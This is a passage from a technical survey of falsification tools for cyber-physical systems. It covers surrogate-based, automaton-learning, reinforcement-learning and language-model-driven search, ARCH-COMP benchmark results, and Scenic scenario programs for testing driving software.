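The Gaussian process approximates only the robustness, but some tools approximate the system's behaviour. They fit a surrogate model to earlier runs and search it instead of the simulator. ARIsTEO does this for models that take hours to simulate once. It runs the real model, fits a surrogate to the recorded inputs and outputs, and uses S-TaLiRo to search the surrogate for a violation. It then tries the resulting input on the real model. If the violation does not occur there, ARIsTEO adds the new run to its data, refits the surrogate and searches again.

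In the contest, ARIsTEO's surrogate had the form

$$y_t = a_1 y_{t-1} + a_2 y_{t-2} + b_1 u_{t-2} + b_2 u_{t-3},$$

which predicts the next output $y_t$ from the last two outputs and two slightly earlier inputs. Fitting it means finding four coefficients, or more if there are several signals. It is very cheap to run, but because it is linear, it cannot reproduce a gearbox that responds differently in each gear. Checking on the real model removes false violations. It does not help with real failures that the surrogate lacks, because the search has no reason to try those inputs.

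One of FlexiFal's two kinds of surrogate is a neural network that maps inputs to outputs. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* describes how the tool searches this network with adversarial attacks, which researchers developed to fool image classifiers, and with neural network verifiers. These attacks can follow the surrogate's gradients even if the real system provides none. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies this variant to reachability requirements, which concern whether the system can enter a given set of states.

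FlexiFal's other surrogate is a decision tree that predicts robustness from the starting state and the input values. Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, for example those with the throttle above 90 in the first segment and the brake below 10 in the second. The tool picks a leaf with a negative prediction, or the one closest to zero if there is none, and simulates inputs from its box. If none of them violates the requirement, the tool runs more simulations and rebuilds the tree. An engineer can read the conditions that lead to a leaf as a rough description of where the system is weak.

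A standard regression tree predicts the average robustness of the training runs in each leaf, so no leaf can have a negative value until the data contain a counterexample. Until then, the tool can only search near the runs that came closest to a violation. Khandait and colleagues also note that FlexiFal's team chose the initial number of simulations for each benchmark by trial and error.

FReaK, which Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, introduced, makes the system look linear by tracking additional quantities. This idea goes back to the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Take a system with two states that evolve as

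$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k + x_k^2.$$

The $x^2$ term makes the system nonlinear. If $z = x^2$ is added as a third state, then $z_{k+1} = 0.81\,z_k$ and $y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k + z_k$, and all three equations are linear. For most real systems, no finite list of extra quantities makes the equations exactly linear, so FReaK fits the best linear model it can to the simulation data.

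Linear models are useful because software can compute their reachable set, which contains every state the model can reach from the permitted starting states and inputs. FReaK combines this set with the formula in a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver searches all the surrogate's trajectories at once for the least robust one, instead of trying one candidate at a time as simulated annealing does. FReaK then runs the real system with that trajectory's starting state and input. If the system satisfies the formula, FReaK uses the new run to improve the surrogate and repeats the process.

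The formula requires yes-or-no variables because it involves choices. For example, a car breaks a speed limit if it exceeds the limit at any one moment, and the variables select that moment. Nested formulas need many more of these variables. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies the resulting mixed-integer program as the bottleneck, since the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. Even a complete search of the reachable set proves nothing about the real system, because the set describes the fitted model's behavior.

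### Learning an automaton

FalCAuN replaces the continuous system with a finite one. It restricts the inputs to a few values at fixed intervals and records only whether each output is above or below thresholds taken from the constants in the formula. For AT1, it records the speed as one of two symbols, meaning "at most 120" or "above 120". The tool can then describe the car as a Mealy machine, a diagram of states in which each input symbol produces an output symbol and leads to a next state.

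To learn the machine, FalCAuN simulates chosen input sequences and groups histories after which the car appears to respond the same way. A model checker, a program that examines all behaviours of a finite machine, then searches the learned machine for a sequence that violates the formula. FalCAuN simulates any sequence the checker finds, and if the simulated car does not violate the formula, the machine was wrong and FalCAuN corrects it. If the checker finds no violation, FalCAuN looks for inputs on which the machine and the simulator disagree.

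With three throttle values and two brake values, there are six possible inputs at each step and about 60 million sequences of ten steps. A small machine can summarise them all, and FalCAuN can reuse it to check other requirements for the same system. However, if the only throttle settings are 0, 50 and 100, the search cannot find a failure that needs the throttle at 35. The control points must also be no further apart than the shortest time bound in the formula, so FalCAuN cannot handle the fuel-control requirement that refers to an interval of 0.05 seconds. The current version can record the highest and lowest values between control points, which prevents false verdicts as long as the formula has no nested temporal operators.

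### Searching over the formula

ForeSee, built on Breach, uses QB-robustness, so it must select which part of a formula to measure before it can minimise anything. It does this with Monte Carlo tree search. The tree is the formula's structure, and each path down it selects a part to measure. At the end of a path, ForeSee runs CMA-ES for ten generations, records its progress as a reward, and passes the reward back up the path.

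A rule called UCB1 decides which branch to try next. It adds a bonus for neglected branches to each branch's average reward:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar r_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average reward of branch $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times ForeSee has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries. The contest setting for $c$ is 0.2. Suppose ForeSee has worked on a requirement's engine-speed part eight times with an average reward of 0.60, and on its road-speed part twice with an average of 0.50. Their scores are 0.75 and 0.80, so it tries the road-speed part next. The bonus stops an unlucky start from ruling out a useful branch.

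ForeSee helps most when a formula combines signals on different scales. AT1 has only one predicate, so there are no branches to choose between and ForeSee becomes a plain CMA-ES search. In a long formula, it may use much of its budget establishing that most branches don't lead to a violation.

### Building the input step by step

Reinforcement learning chooses the input during the run, whereas the tools above usually fix all of it before the simulation starts. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an algorithm in which a learning program, called the agent, observes the system's latest output, chooses the input for the next time step, and receives a reward calculated from the run so far. At the end of the run, the tool checks the complete trajectory against the formula. If the trajectory satisfies the formula, the agent starts a new run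 with what it has learned. The tool records the inputs, so a tester can replay a counterexample without the agent.

The agent can react to events, for instance by braking when the engine is about to exceed 3,000 revolutions per minute. To reward the agent during a run, the tool must score an unfinished trajectory. The 2018 algorithm therefore handles requirements of the form "always $\varphi$" in which $\varphi$ depends only on what has already happened.

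CRLFal (2026) keeps this scheme but takes the reward from causation monitoring, so the agent still gets useful feedback after an early bad moment has fixed the robustness. The agent has two neural networks. The actor takes the system's current output and produces the next input, and the critic estimates the total future reward from using that input in that situation. Training adjusts the actor towards inputs with high estimated reward. In the contest, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward ten steps later counts for about 90 per cent of an immediate one.

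CRLFal was limited to 100 simulations in the contest. It can learn from so few because each run provides a training example at every step, and the tool stores up to 10,000 of these for reuse. But the two networks start with no information about the system, and a reward that doesn't reflect which steps matter would train them towards harmless behaviour. The reward also doesn't depend on how likely an input is, unlike in the reinforcement learning methods that look for the most probable failure.

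### Language models as proposers

All these methods treat an input as a list of numbers, so they can't use the fact that increasing a dimension called "throttle" probably makes the car go faster. LLM-Falsifier and GLLMPro, both from 2026, use a large language model to propose inputs because it can draw on general knowledge of what such names mean.

LLM-Falsifier runs on Ψ-TaLiRo and replaces its optimiser with a language model. Before the search starts, a parser extracts the names and ranges of the inputs from the Simulink file and the names of the relevant outputs from the formula. LLM-Falsifier then prompts the model for one new input with a lower robustness. The prompt contains the formula, the name and range of each control point, and the ten most recent runs. For each run, it lists the input, the robustness, the outputs at the times of the control points, and the critical time, which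 is the instant that determines the robustness. Because the prompt keeps recent runs regardless of their robustness, a run that came close to a violation drops out after ten more simulations.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how much each kind of information helps by adding one kind at a time. When the small model gpt-5-nano was given only numbered inputs and robustness values, its successful attempts to falsify AT1 took 25.2 simulations on average. With the formula and signal names, they took 1.4. The researchers also examined the written reasoning of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, which predicted before any simulation that full throttle and no brake would break the speed limit. For the requirement that combines engine speed with road speed, it identified the need to keep the engine slow while the car gained speed early. These explanations may not apply to the model behind the paper's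 main results, whose full reasoning OpenAI does not make available. The transmission benchmark has also been public for about a decade, so it may have been included in a language model's training data. The comparison of prompts cannot distinguish recall of the benchmark from reasoning about the names.

LLM-Falsifier computes the critical time alongside the robustness by following the structure of the formula:

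- For a predicate, it is the time at which the tool evaluates the predicate.
- "Not" leaves it unchanged.
- For "and", it comes from the part with the lower robustness.
- For "always", the tool finds the moment when the inner formula has its lowest robustness, and takes the critical time of the inner formula there.
- For "eventually", it does the same at the moment of highest robustness.
- For "until", it comes from whichever of the two margins is smaller at the best moment for the switch.

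If several moments tie, the tool takes the earliest.

When a formula has nested operators, finding the critical time means working inwards through them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example $\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\mathbf{F}_{[1,3]}(x \ge 0)$, which requires the signal $x$ to be at least zero at some point between 1 and 3 seconds after every moment in the first 10 seconds. The "eventually" part has its lowest robustness at 2 seconds, but that value comes from the signal at 3 seconds, so the critical time is 3 seconds. Lowering the signal slightly at that point reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54. The prompt includes the signal values at the critical time, which identifies the part of the trajectory the language model should change. The prompt cannot show how to change that part, because the tool controls only the inputs.

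The scale problem also affects the critical time. If the engine peaks at 3,200 revolutions per minute in a run of the engine-and-road-speed requirement, the critical time is at that peak, because "or" takes the larger of its two margins. The prompt then highlights the engine but gives no critical time for the road speed, so the model has to work out that half of the task from the formula.

GLLMPro also gives the language model the formula, the signal names and the robustness of earlier runs, but has it generate up to eight inputs at a time. A filter discards any that are malformed, outside the permitted ranges or identical to an earlier test, and only inputs that reach the simulator count towards the budget. With each proposal, the model outputs a short reason and a list of the earlier tests it builds on. After the search, an engineer can use these links to see whether the model mostly refined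 old candidates or explored new regions.

Language models do less well when names carry little information or the robustness is flat. LLM-Falsifier's main configuration found no violation of two of the gear requirements within 100 simulations. It also took 81.8 seconds per iteration on the transmission car, and a conventional optimiser could run many simulations of a fast model in that time. The approach therefore makes most sense when each simulation is slow.

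### What each tool needs

All of these tools work without gradients from the system under test, but they must be able to run it many times. Their other requirements vary more and can rule out a tool regardless of its search method.

| Tool | Software it relies on | What the tester must also provide or accept |
|---|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo | MATLAB | A Simulink model with input ports, or a MATLAB function |
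| Breach | MATLAB | A choice of input shape and optimiser |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Python | A function that runs the system; MATLAB only for Simulink models |
| ARIsTEO | MATLAB and S-TaLiRo | A form for the surrogate |
| FlexiFal (decision tree) | scikit-learn, a Python library, and Breach | Piecewise-constant inputs and a starting number of simulations |
| FReaK | A solver for mixed-integer linear programs | Enough solving time for complicated formulas |
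| FalCAuN | The model checker LTSmin | A Simulink model and a short list of permitted input values |
| ForeSee | MATLAB and Breach | A formula with several parts, if the tree search is to help |
| CRLFal | MATLAB's reinforcement learning toolbox | A system that can return outputs during a run |
| LLM-Falsifier | Ψ-TaLiRo and access to a language model | Meaningful signal names |
| GLLMPro | The stgem testing library and access to a language model | Meaningful signal names |

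The tools depend on MATLAB because the field began in the car industry, where Simulink was already the usual modelling tool. Khandait and colleagues report growing interest in Python models and plan to add Python benchmarks to the contest, which would open it to tools that cannot run Simulink.

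## Controlled comparisons of falsification tools

To compare search methods fairly, researchers have to run them on the same models with the same budget. The main venue for such comparisons is the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly contest held since 2017 by a workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. Eight tools entered in 2026: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo. FReaK, which performed best on most requirements in 2025, did not take part.

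### Models and rules

Khandait and colleagues describe seven established models and five synthetic ones. The established models include the automatic transmission, the line of five cars and the F-16 aircraft from earlier examples, as well as an engine's fuel controller and a pacemaker. Neural networks control the other two, the levitating magnet and a steam condenser. The magnet must settle within a tolerance of 0.005 plus 3 per cent of its target, or 0.065 for a target of 2. A variant of this requirement raises the percentage to 4, which widens the tolerance to 0.085 and makes a violation harder to find. The condenser's network is recurrent, which means it carries information from one time step to the next. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last 5 seconds of a 35-second run, and the tester can vary the input only between 3.99 and 4.01.

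The organisers wanted most of these requirements to be breakable. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, explain that they set the limits for the fuel controller so that falsification is possible but reasonably hard, and the limits for the transmission so that it is somewhat difficult. The requirements for the five cars are artificial and are meant to show how complicated formulas affect the search. A high score therefore shows that a tool can find violations in problems designed to have them, whereas an engineer testing a new system does not know whether any exist.

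Each team runs its tool ten times on every requirement because most of the methods involve chance. Each run may use up to 1,500 simulations. The teams use their own computers, so the contest compares the number of simulations rather than running time.

The contest has two input formats. In the free format, Instance 1, a team chooses its own parameterisation and may use any piecewise continuous signal within the permitted range. The fixed format, Instance 2, prescribes piecewise-constant signals. For example, the throttle and brake of the transmission car can change at most every 5 seconds, and the magnet's target takes exactly three values in 40 seconds.

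### Falsification rate and mean simulations

The main score is the falsification rate. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) defines it as $K/N$, where $N$ is the number of independent runs with a fixed budget and $K$ is the number that find a counterexample. The rate depends on the budget. If a share $p$ of the permitted inputs violates the requirement, random sampling with a budget of $B$ simulations has an expected rate of

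$$1 - (1 - p)^B.$$

A failure that occurs on one input in 1,500 would thus be found in about 63 per cent of runs with the contest's budget, but in only 6 per cent of runs with a budget of 100.

Ten runs give a rough estimate of a tool's success rate. A tool whose true rate is 74 per cent still has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten. ForeSee falsified AT1, the speed limit for the transmission car, in five runs in 2025 and eight in 2026, although its team described the same settings in both years.

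The contest also reports the mean number of simulations over successful runs only, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. On the magnet requirement in the free format, the mean is 25.0 for ARIsTEO and 38.6 for random sampling, but ARIsTEO succeeded in three runs out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten. If ARIsTEO's seven failed runs used their full budgets, it ran 10,575 simulations to find three counterexamples, or 3,525 for each, compared with 38.6 for random sampling.

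For very rare failures, the mean hardly depends on how rare they are. When random sampling does find such a failure, it is about equally likely to do so at any point in the budget, so the mean tends towards 750 whether one input in 100,000 or one in a million causes the failure.

### Results from 2026

The table below gives some of the 2026 results for the fixed format. Each cell shows the number of successful runs out of ten, then the reported mean number of simulations. ConBO-LS is the optimiser that Ψ-TaLiRo used.

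| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s (AT2) | 10 (18.8) | 10 (83.4) | 10 (20.7) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (13.7) |
| Gap between the last two cars at most 40 (CC1) | 10 (16.4) | 10 (32.5) | 10 (5.1) | 10 (38.8) | 10 (2.4) | 10 (18.0) |
| Car speed below 120 for 20 s (AT1) | 0 | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1.0) | 5 (1,131.7) |
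| If the engine stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed below 50 for 8 s (AT6b) | 10 (472.2) | 9 (293.6) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) | 6 (782.2) |
| Magnet settles near its target (NN) | 10 (277.2) | 10 (52.9) | – | 10 (126.6) | 10 (158.2) | 10 (75.9) |
| Same, with the wider tolerance | – | 1 (305.0) | – | 5 (808.8) | 10 (170.1) | 0 |

On the two easiest requirements, AT2 and CC1, the tools perform about the same as random sampling. The difference is large on AT1, even though its counterexample is simple: the driver holds the throttle open. Random sampling failed to find it in 15,000 attempts, probably because several control points have to be near their extremes at once.

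A neural controller doesn't by itself make a requirement hard to falsify. Every method in the table falsified the magnet requirement in all of its reported runs, but most became unreliable after a small change in the tolerance. No entrant reported a counterexample for the steam condenser in 2026, and it is unclear whether this reflects the controller or the searches.

### How strong random sampling is

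In their comparison with the 2025 contest, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list results for 21 requirements in the free format. They give random sampling a score of zero on four of these (the two magnet variants, the F-16 and the condenser), but *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) states that nobody ran it on those four. Random sampling succeeded in all ten runs on 12 of the other 17.

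Random sampling was also sometimes faster than the tools. On CC5, a nested requirement for the five cars, it needed 28.5 simulations on average, while ARIsTEO, the best 2025 entrant there, needed 31.4. In the 2026 results for the free format, it needed a mean of 7.6 simulations on AT2, fewer than every other method except Part-X, another optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo, which needed 6.7. A mean of 7.6 implies that roughly one input in eight breaks the requirement. When violations are that common, an optimiser has little time to learn before a random draw finds one.

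The choice of input format can matter more than the choice of tool. Random sampling falsified AT51, the requirement to stay in first gear after shifting into it, in one run out of ten in the free format and in all ten runs, after 20.5 simulations on average, in the fixed format. The fixed format makes the pedals jump, which probably causes more rapid gear changes. On the magnet requirement, random sampling did worse in the fixed format, needing 277.2 simulations on average instead of 38.6. ConBO-LS improved from 366.9 to 75.9 on the same requirement, so which of the two needs fewer simulations depends on the format.

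Success on a benchmark that random sampling also solves is weak evidence that a method would find a rare failure. An engineer who wants to know whether an elaborate search is worth the extra effort therefore needs to compare it with random sampling in the same input format.

### The language-model results

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier, which gets each new input from a language model, with the 2025 contest entrants on 21 requirements. They ranked the tools by falsification rate and used the mean number of simulations to separate tools with equal rates. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two on which it tied for first. FReaK was the best contest entrant on 20 of the 21 requirements, so it was usually the tool LLM-Falsifier had to beat.

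On six requirements, LLM-Falsifier found a counterexample in its first simulation in every run. Some of its other wins are narrow. On AT6b, it needed 4.7 simulations on average and FReaK needed 6.2, a difference that might disappear with another ten runs. Its lead is much larger on a requirement that every pair of neighbouring cars stay more than 7.5 apart, where the means are 9.0 and 110.5 simulations.

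To limit costs, the researchers stopped each LLM-Falsifier run after 100 simulations instead of 1,500, which they note may understate its success rate. On CC4, another requirement for the five cars, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in five of its ten runs, after 58.6 simulations on average, and ranked third. Counting the failed runs at 100 simulations each, it used about 159 simulations per counterexample, slightly fewer than FReaK's 177. FReaK ranked first because it succeeded in all ten runs.

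On the magnet requirement, the language model in LLM-Falsifier steered the search away from failures that random sampling would have found. LLM-Falsifier falsified the requirement in one run out of ten, after 97 simulations, whereas random sampling succeeded in all ten runs. The cap does not explain the difference, because random sampling needed a mean of 38.6 simulations and would be expected to succeed in about 93 per cent of runs even if it had to stop at 100.

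Informative signal names explain part of this pattern. The researchers gave the smaller model, gpt-5-nano, increasing amounts of information, as described earlier for AT1. With only numbered inputs and robustness values, it needed an average of 11.4 simulations to falsify CC1. With the formula and the names, it needed one. Finding a violation of these requirements mostly requires knowing which input is the throttle. On CC5, however, the same information reduced the model's successful runs from ten to five and raised its mean number of simulations from 12.0 to 59.0, which is worse than random sampling.

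Names cannot explain every success. On one magnet variant, which restricts the target to values between 1.95 and 2.05, FReaK needed 192.3 simulations to find a violation. gpt-5-nano found one in its first simulation in all ten runs, even when the prompt contained no names or formula and the model had nothing to reason from. An obvious default, such as the middle of every range, may happen to violate the requirement, or the set-up may have differed from the one the contest tools used.

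Simple rules of thumb can also be effective. In 2021 the Breach team had its tool start with up to 64 inputs that set every control point to one end of its range. Ernst and colleagues note that when Breach consistently finds a violation within 100 simulations, extreme inputs or a quick random exploration are probably enough to solve the problem. Full throttle without braking is one such extreme input. But ten control points have 1,024 combinations of extremes, and a tool that uses the meaning of the word "throttle" can try the right one first.

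Another possible explanation is that the model memorized the benchmarks during training. Testing with misleading names would help separate the two explanations, because a model that relies on the names should fail, while one that has memorized the solution and can identify it from the formula might still succeed. A new, unpublished system would be an even better test.

A second set of results comes from GLLMPro, which used GPT-5, the fixed format and the full budget of 1,500 simulations. It falsified AT1 and AT2 in the first simulation of every run. It also had the best result of any 2026 entrant on the magnet requirement with the wider tolerance, where no other tool succeeded in more than five runs. That result is harder to attribute to an obvious extreme input than those on AT1 and AT2. On CC5, however, GLLMPro succeeded in only seven runs, with a mean of 250.9 simulations, while random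 sampling succeeded in all ten with a mean of 37.4. GLLMPro also kept the benchmark's original signal names, so its results do not settle whether the language model recalled the benchmark.

### Checking the submitted counterexamples

Until 2021 the contest collected only statistics on success, but that year Ernst and colleagues began to collect the falsifying inputs and check them independently. The checks uncovered configuration errors and differences between computations. They exempted a wind-turbine model from the check because it contained 13 preset wind signals and nobody could establish how these interacted with the signals the tools supplied. They also found that the 2019 report had printed the wrong starting angles for the F-16, although the teams had used the right ones.

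The checker now tests whether each input stays within its permitted range, whether it breaks the requirement, and whether the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. It does not yet support the F-16 or the synthetic models, and it did not confirm every submission for the other models. Some disagreements arose because rounding pushed throttle angles onto a forbidden limit, and others came from FalCAuN's sampled-time verdicts, but nobody has fully explained the rest. Part-X reported ten successes on each of two fuel-control requirements, and the checker confirmed none of them.

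The magnet model causes the most trouble. The checker rejected several counterexamples from ARIsTEO and ATheNA, but manual inspection found them correct. Khandait and colleagues explained in 2025 that the checker's developer had left the contest and that they had no time to find the fault, so they counted the results as valid. They remain unconfirmed in the 2026 tables. Random sampling's ten successes on this model in the free format are also unconfirmed. The checker did confirm all ten from ForeSee and all ten from ConBO-LS, so the requirement can fail, although some individual scores are uncertain.

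A counterexample may fail the check because of a problem with the tool, the checker or the file format. Acting on a counterexample requires replaying it on the original model, which is possible here because the contest publishes its models and validation data.

### Why there is no winner

Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner because, they say, no tool has a definitive advantage, some teams tackled only part of the benchmark, and some tools need time-consuming tuning for each experiment. The tables contain further differences that a ranking would hide.

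CRLFal and FlexiFal handle only the fixed format, and their teams copied the results into the table for the free format. The counterexamples are valid in both formats because a piecewise-constant signal is also piecewise continuous, but the copied results add no new evidence about these tools. CRLFal falsified all ten transmission requirements in every run despite its limit of 100 simulations, while most of the other tools could use 1,500.

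ConBO-LS shares one budget among a model's requirements, so it has an average of only 150 simulations for each of the ten transmission requirements. Its reported means also appear to include failed runs. On CC4 in the fixed format, it has one success, a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500. If these figures covered only the successful run, the mean and median would be equal. They fit an average over all ten runs, with nine failures counted at 1,500 simulations and one success after 373. Counting failures this way would make its means look worse than those of tools that leave them out.

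The reverse-engineering behind ATheNA's hand-written scores does not count towards the budget, and it did not always help. On AT1, ATheNA failed in all ten runs in both formats. On the magnet requirement, its mean was 198.3 in the free format, about five times that of random sampling. An engineer facing a new system would also need trial runs like those used to find the smallest initial data set with which FlexiFal still found a counterexample.

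### Synthetic benchmarks

Falsification has few public benchmarks, and tool developers have worked on the same ones for years. The program FalBenchGen generates new ones from a formula instead of a physical system. It trains a network to reproduce input and output traces chosen to fit the formula, so its designers can try to build in a violation for the tools to find. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the resulting models as long short-term memory networks, a common kind of recurrent network, each trained on synthetic data designed for a particular safety property.

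The contest has used five of these models, SB1 to SB5, since 2025. Each takes one or two inputs between 0 and 1 and runs for 24 seconds. The inputs can change at most every 6 seconds, so a search chooses only four or eight numbers, but the models are still difficult to falsify. Khandait and colleagues reported in 2025 that no entrant had falsified SB2, and the 2026 tables still contain no success. SB2 requires that, at every moment in the first 18 seconds, the output either is above 90 or falls below 50 within the next 6 seconds. To falsify this, a tool must find inputs for which the output is at most 90 at some moment in that period and stays at or above 50 for the next 6 seconds.

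The trained network only approximates the traces it learned from, so it may not reproduce a violation present in the training data. The tools may have failed to falsify SB2 because they are too weak or because the model contains no violation within the permitted inputs.

The other synthetic results also need careful interpretation. In 2025, FlexiFal averaged 7,000 simulations on SB1, 4,250 on SB4 and 4,000 on SB5, far above the contest's limit of 1,500. The 2026 table omits all three results.

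The synthetic models would make a useful test for language models, because their outputs have names such as "b", which reveal nothing about what the signals do. Neither language-model tool has a published score on them. LLM-Falsifier's developers tested only the free format, which excludes them, and the 2026 tables have no entries for GLLMPro on these models.

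## Scenario languages that describe distributions of tests

Control points suit an input such as a throttle, because any list of numbers within the limits gives a signal that a driver could produce. They work poorly for camera images, because a colour image of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels consists of about seven million numbers, and almost every choice of those numbers is noise. A tester can search over the positions of other vehicles instead, but most of those choices are useless too. As Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenic*, placing a dozen cars uniformly at random leaves some facing sideways and others overlapping.

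Other drivers are also hard to describe because they react to the tested car. A driver who pulls out when that car is 15 metres away will do so at a different time in each run, so no signal fixed in advance can describe this behaviour.

Scenic, the language that Fremont and colleagues introduced in that paper, lets testers write such relations directly. It is a probabilistic programming language, so a program can draw values at random and defines a probability distribution over its possible results. The 2019 version described still scenes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added moving road users in a longer paper whose main title is also *Scenic*.

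### A parked car pulls out

The program below is written in Scenic 3, the current major version. It describes a parked car that pulls out ahead of the tested car.

```
 1  model scenic.domains.driving.model
 2
 3  behavior PullOut(trigger, speed):
 4      while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
 5          wait
 6      try:
 7          do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=speed, laneToFollow=ego.lane)
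 8      interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < 7:
 9          take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)
10
11  ego = new Car
12  place = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
13  parked = new Car left of place by Range(0.2, 0.6),
14      facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection,
15      with behavior PullOut(Range(10, 25), Range(3, 8))
16
17  require (distance from ego to parked) > 30
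18  require[0.5] (distance from ego to parked) < 40
19  terminate after 20 seconds
```

Line 1 loads a driving library, which supplies the road map, the `Car` class and ready-made behaviours. Several simulators support this library, so the same program can run in any of them.

Lines 3 to 9 define the parked driver's behaviour. Scenic divides time into steps, and `wait` does nothing for one step. Once the tested car comes within the trigger distance, the driver starts to follow that car's lane. Scenic then checks the condition in line 8 at the start of every step. If the tested car is less than 7 metres away, Scenic suspends the lane-following and applies the brake fully for one step. When the gap widens again, the lane-following resumes where it stopped. This simulates a driver who pulls out, notices the approaching car and stops halfway into the lane. The tester can add the braking without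 changing the library's lane-following code.

Line 11 creates the tested car, which Scenic calls `ego`. The program gives it no position, so Scenic uses the class's default, which places the car at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The program also gives the car no behaviour, because the software under test will drive it.

Line 12 picks a random point on the part of the kerb visible from the tested car. Line 13 puts the near side of the parked car between 0.2 and 0.6 metres from that point. The position of the car's centre also depends on its width, and so on the car model, which is random by default. Scenic orders these steps automatically, choosing the model first, then looking up the width and calculating the position. Line 14 turns the car by up to 5 degrees from the direction of the road at that spot. Without the words `relative to roadDirection`,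 the car would face within 5 degrees of north. Line 15 draws the trigger distance in metres and the speed in metres per second.

Line 17 is a hard requirement, which every scene must meet. It ensures that the parked driver has not started to move when the run begins. Line 18 is a soft requirement, which Scenic enforces with probability 0.5 and otherwise ignores. Fremont and colleagues say this makes the condition hold in at least half of all scenes.

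That guarantee depends on when Scenic makes the random choice. Suppose that only 10 per cent of the scenes that meet the other requirements have a gap below 40 metres. If Scenic chooses once per scene whether to enforce line 18 and keeps that choice until it finds a suitable scene, the condition holds in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55 per cent of scenes. If it chose again after every rejected draw, most rejections would occur when line 18 was enforced, and the condition would hold in only 18 per cent of scenes.

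A `require` statement in Scenic limits which tests take place, and Scenic discards any run that breaks it. If a tester expressed $\varphi$, the requirement that a falsifier tries to break, as `require always` followed by "the tested car keeps 5 metres from the parked car", Scenic would discard the failures that the search was meant to find. The tester has to check $\varphi$ separately, for example with VerifAI, a toolkit that computes the robustness of each run and can use it to choose the next values.

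### Drawing scenes

Write $p(s)$ for the probability density with which the program's random statements produce a scene $s$, and $R$ for the set of scenes that meet every hard requirement. Ignoring soft requirements, the program stands for the distribution

$$p(s \mid R) = \frac{p(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{s \in R\}}{\Pr(R)}.$$

Scenic samples from this distribution by rejection. It draws a scene, checks the requirements, and starts again if any fails. Each draw succeeds with probability $\Pr(R)$, so an accepted scene takes $1/\Pr(R)$ draws on average. The 2020 version also checks by default that every object lies within the permitted area, overlaps no other object, and is visible from the tested car.

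Suppose a program places two cars, each 2 metres wide, on a straight road 8 metres wide, and draws the centre of each car uniformly and independently across the road. A car fits on the road only if its centre is at least 1 metre from both edges, which happens in 75 per cent of draws. Both cars fit in 56 per cent of pairs. If one in ten of the pairs that fit also meets the other requirements, the acceptance rate is 5.6 per cent, and the program draws about 18 pairs on average to produce one scene.

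Scenic can reduce rejections by pruning, which removes positions that are certain to be rejected before sampling begins. In this example, it would remove the outer metre on each side of the road. Every remaining position passes the first check, so the acceptance rate rises to 10 per cent and a scene takes ten draws on average. Pruning removes only positions that Scenic would have rejected anyway, so it doesn't change the distribution.

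Scenic can also prune using directions, widths and speeds. If two cars must face each other within 30 metres, it can remove every stretch of road that has no oncoming lane within that distance. If three cars must drive side by side, it can remove narrow roads with no other road near enough to hold part of the group. If a car must reach a junction within 10 seconds and can't exceed 15 metres per second, it has to start within 150 metres of the junction. Pruning by speed saves the most time per rejection, because the problem would otherwise show up only after Scenic had simulated the run.

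Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds, and that pruning could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more. In general, rejection sampling has no such limit, and it never stops if no scene can meet the requirements. For full driving software, though, sampling takes little time compared with simulation. Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, connected Scenic 3 to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Drawing a scene with up to 16 other vehicles took less than 0.1 seconds, while simulating each scene took between 103 and 155 seconds on average.

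Hard requirements also change the frequency of features that they do not refer to. On a sharply bending road, little of the kerb beyond 30 metres is in the tested car's view, so Scenic rejects most draws there because of line 17. The accepted scenes therefore have a higher proportion of straight roads than the map does.

### Behaviours, combinations and Scenic 3

A program with moving objects produces a starting scene and a policy, which maps the history of the run so far to each road user's next actions. The simulator computes the effects of those actions. A brake command may stop a car sooner in one simulator than in another, so the same program can produce different trajectories and failures in each.

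Testers can turn Scenic programs into modules and run them at the same time or one after the other, or use an interrupt to switch between them. Scenic can also choose among modules at random. Fremont and colleagues give the example of a driver running a red light, a pedestrian stepping into the road and a parked car, with weights of 2, 1 and 1. The red-light driver appears half the time, but on a road with no shoulder to park on, Scenic drops the parked car and that driver's share rises to two thirds. The mix of events a system faces therefore depends on the map as well as the weights.

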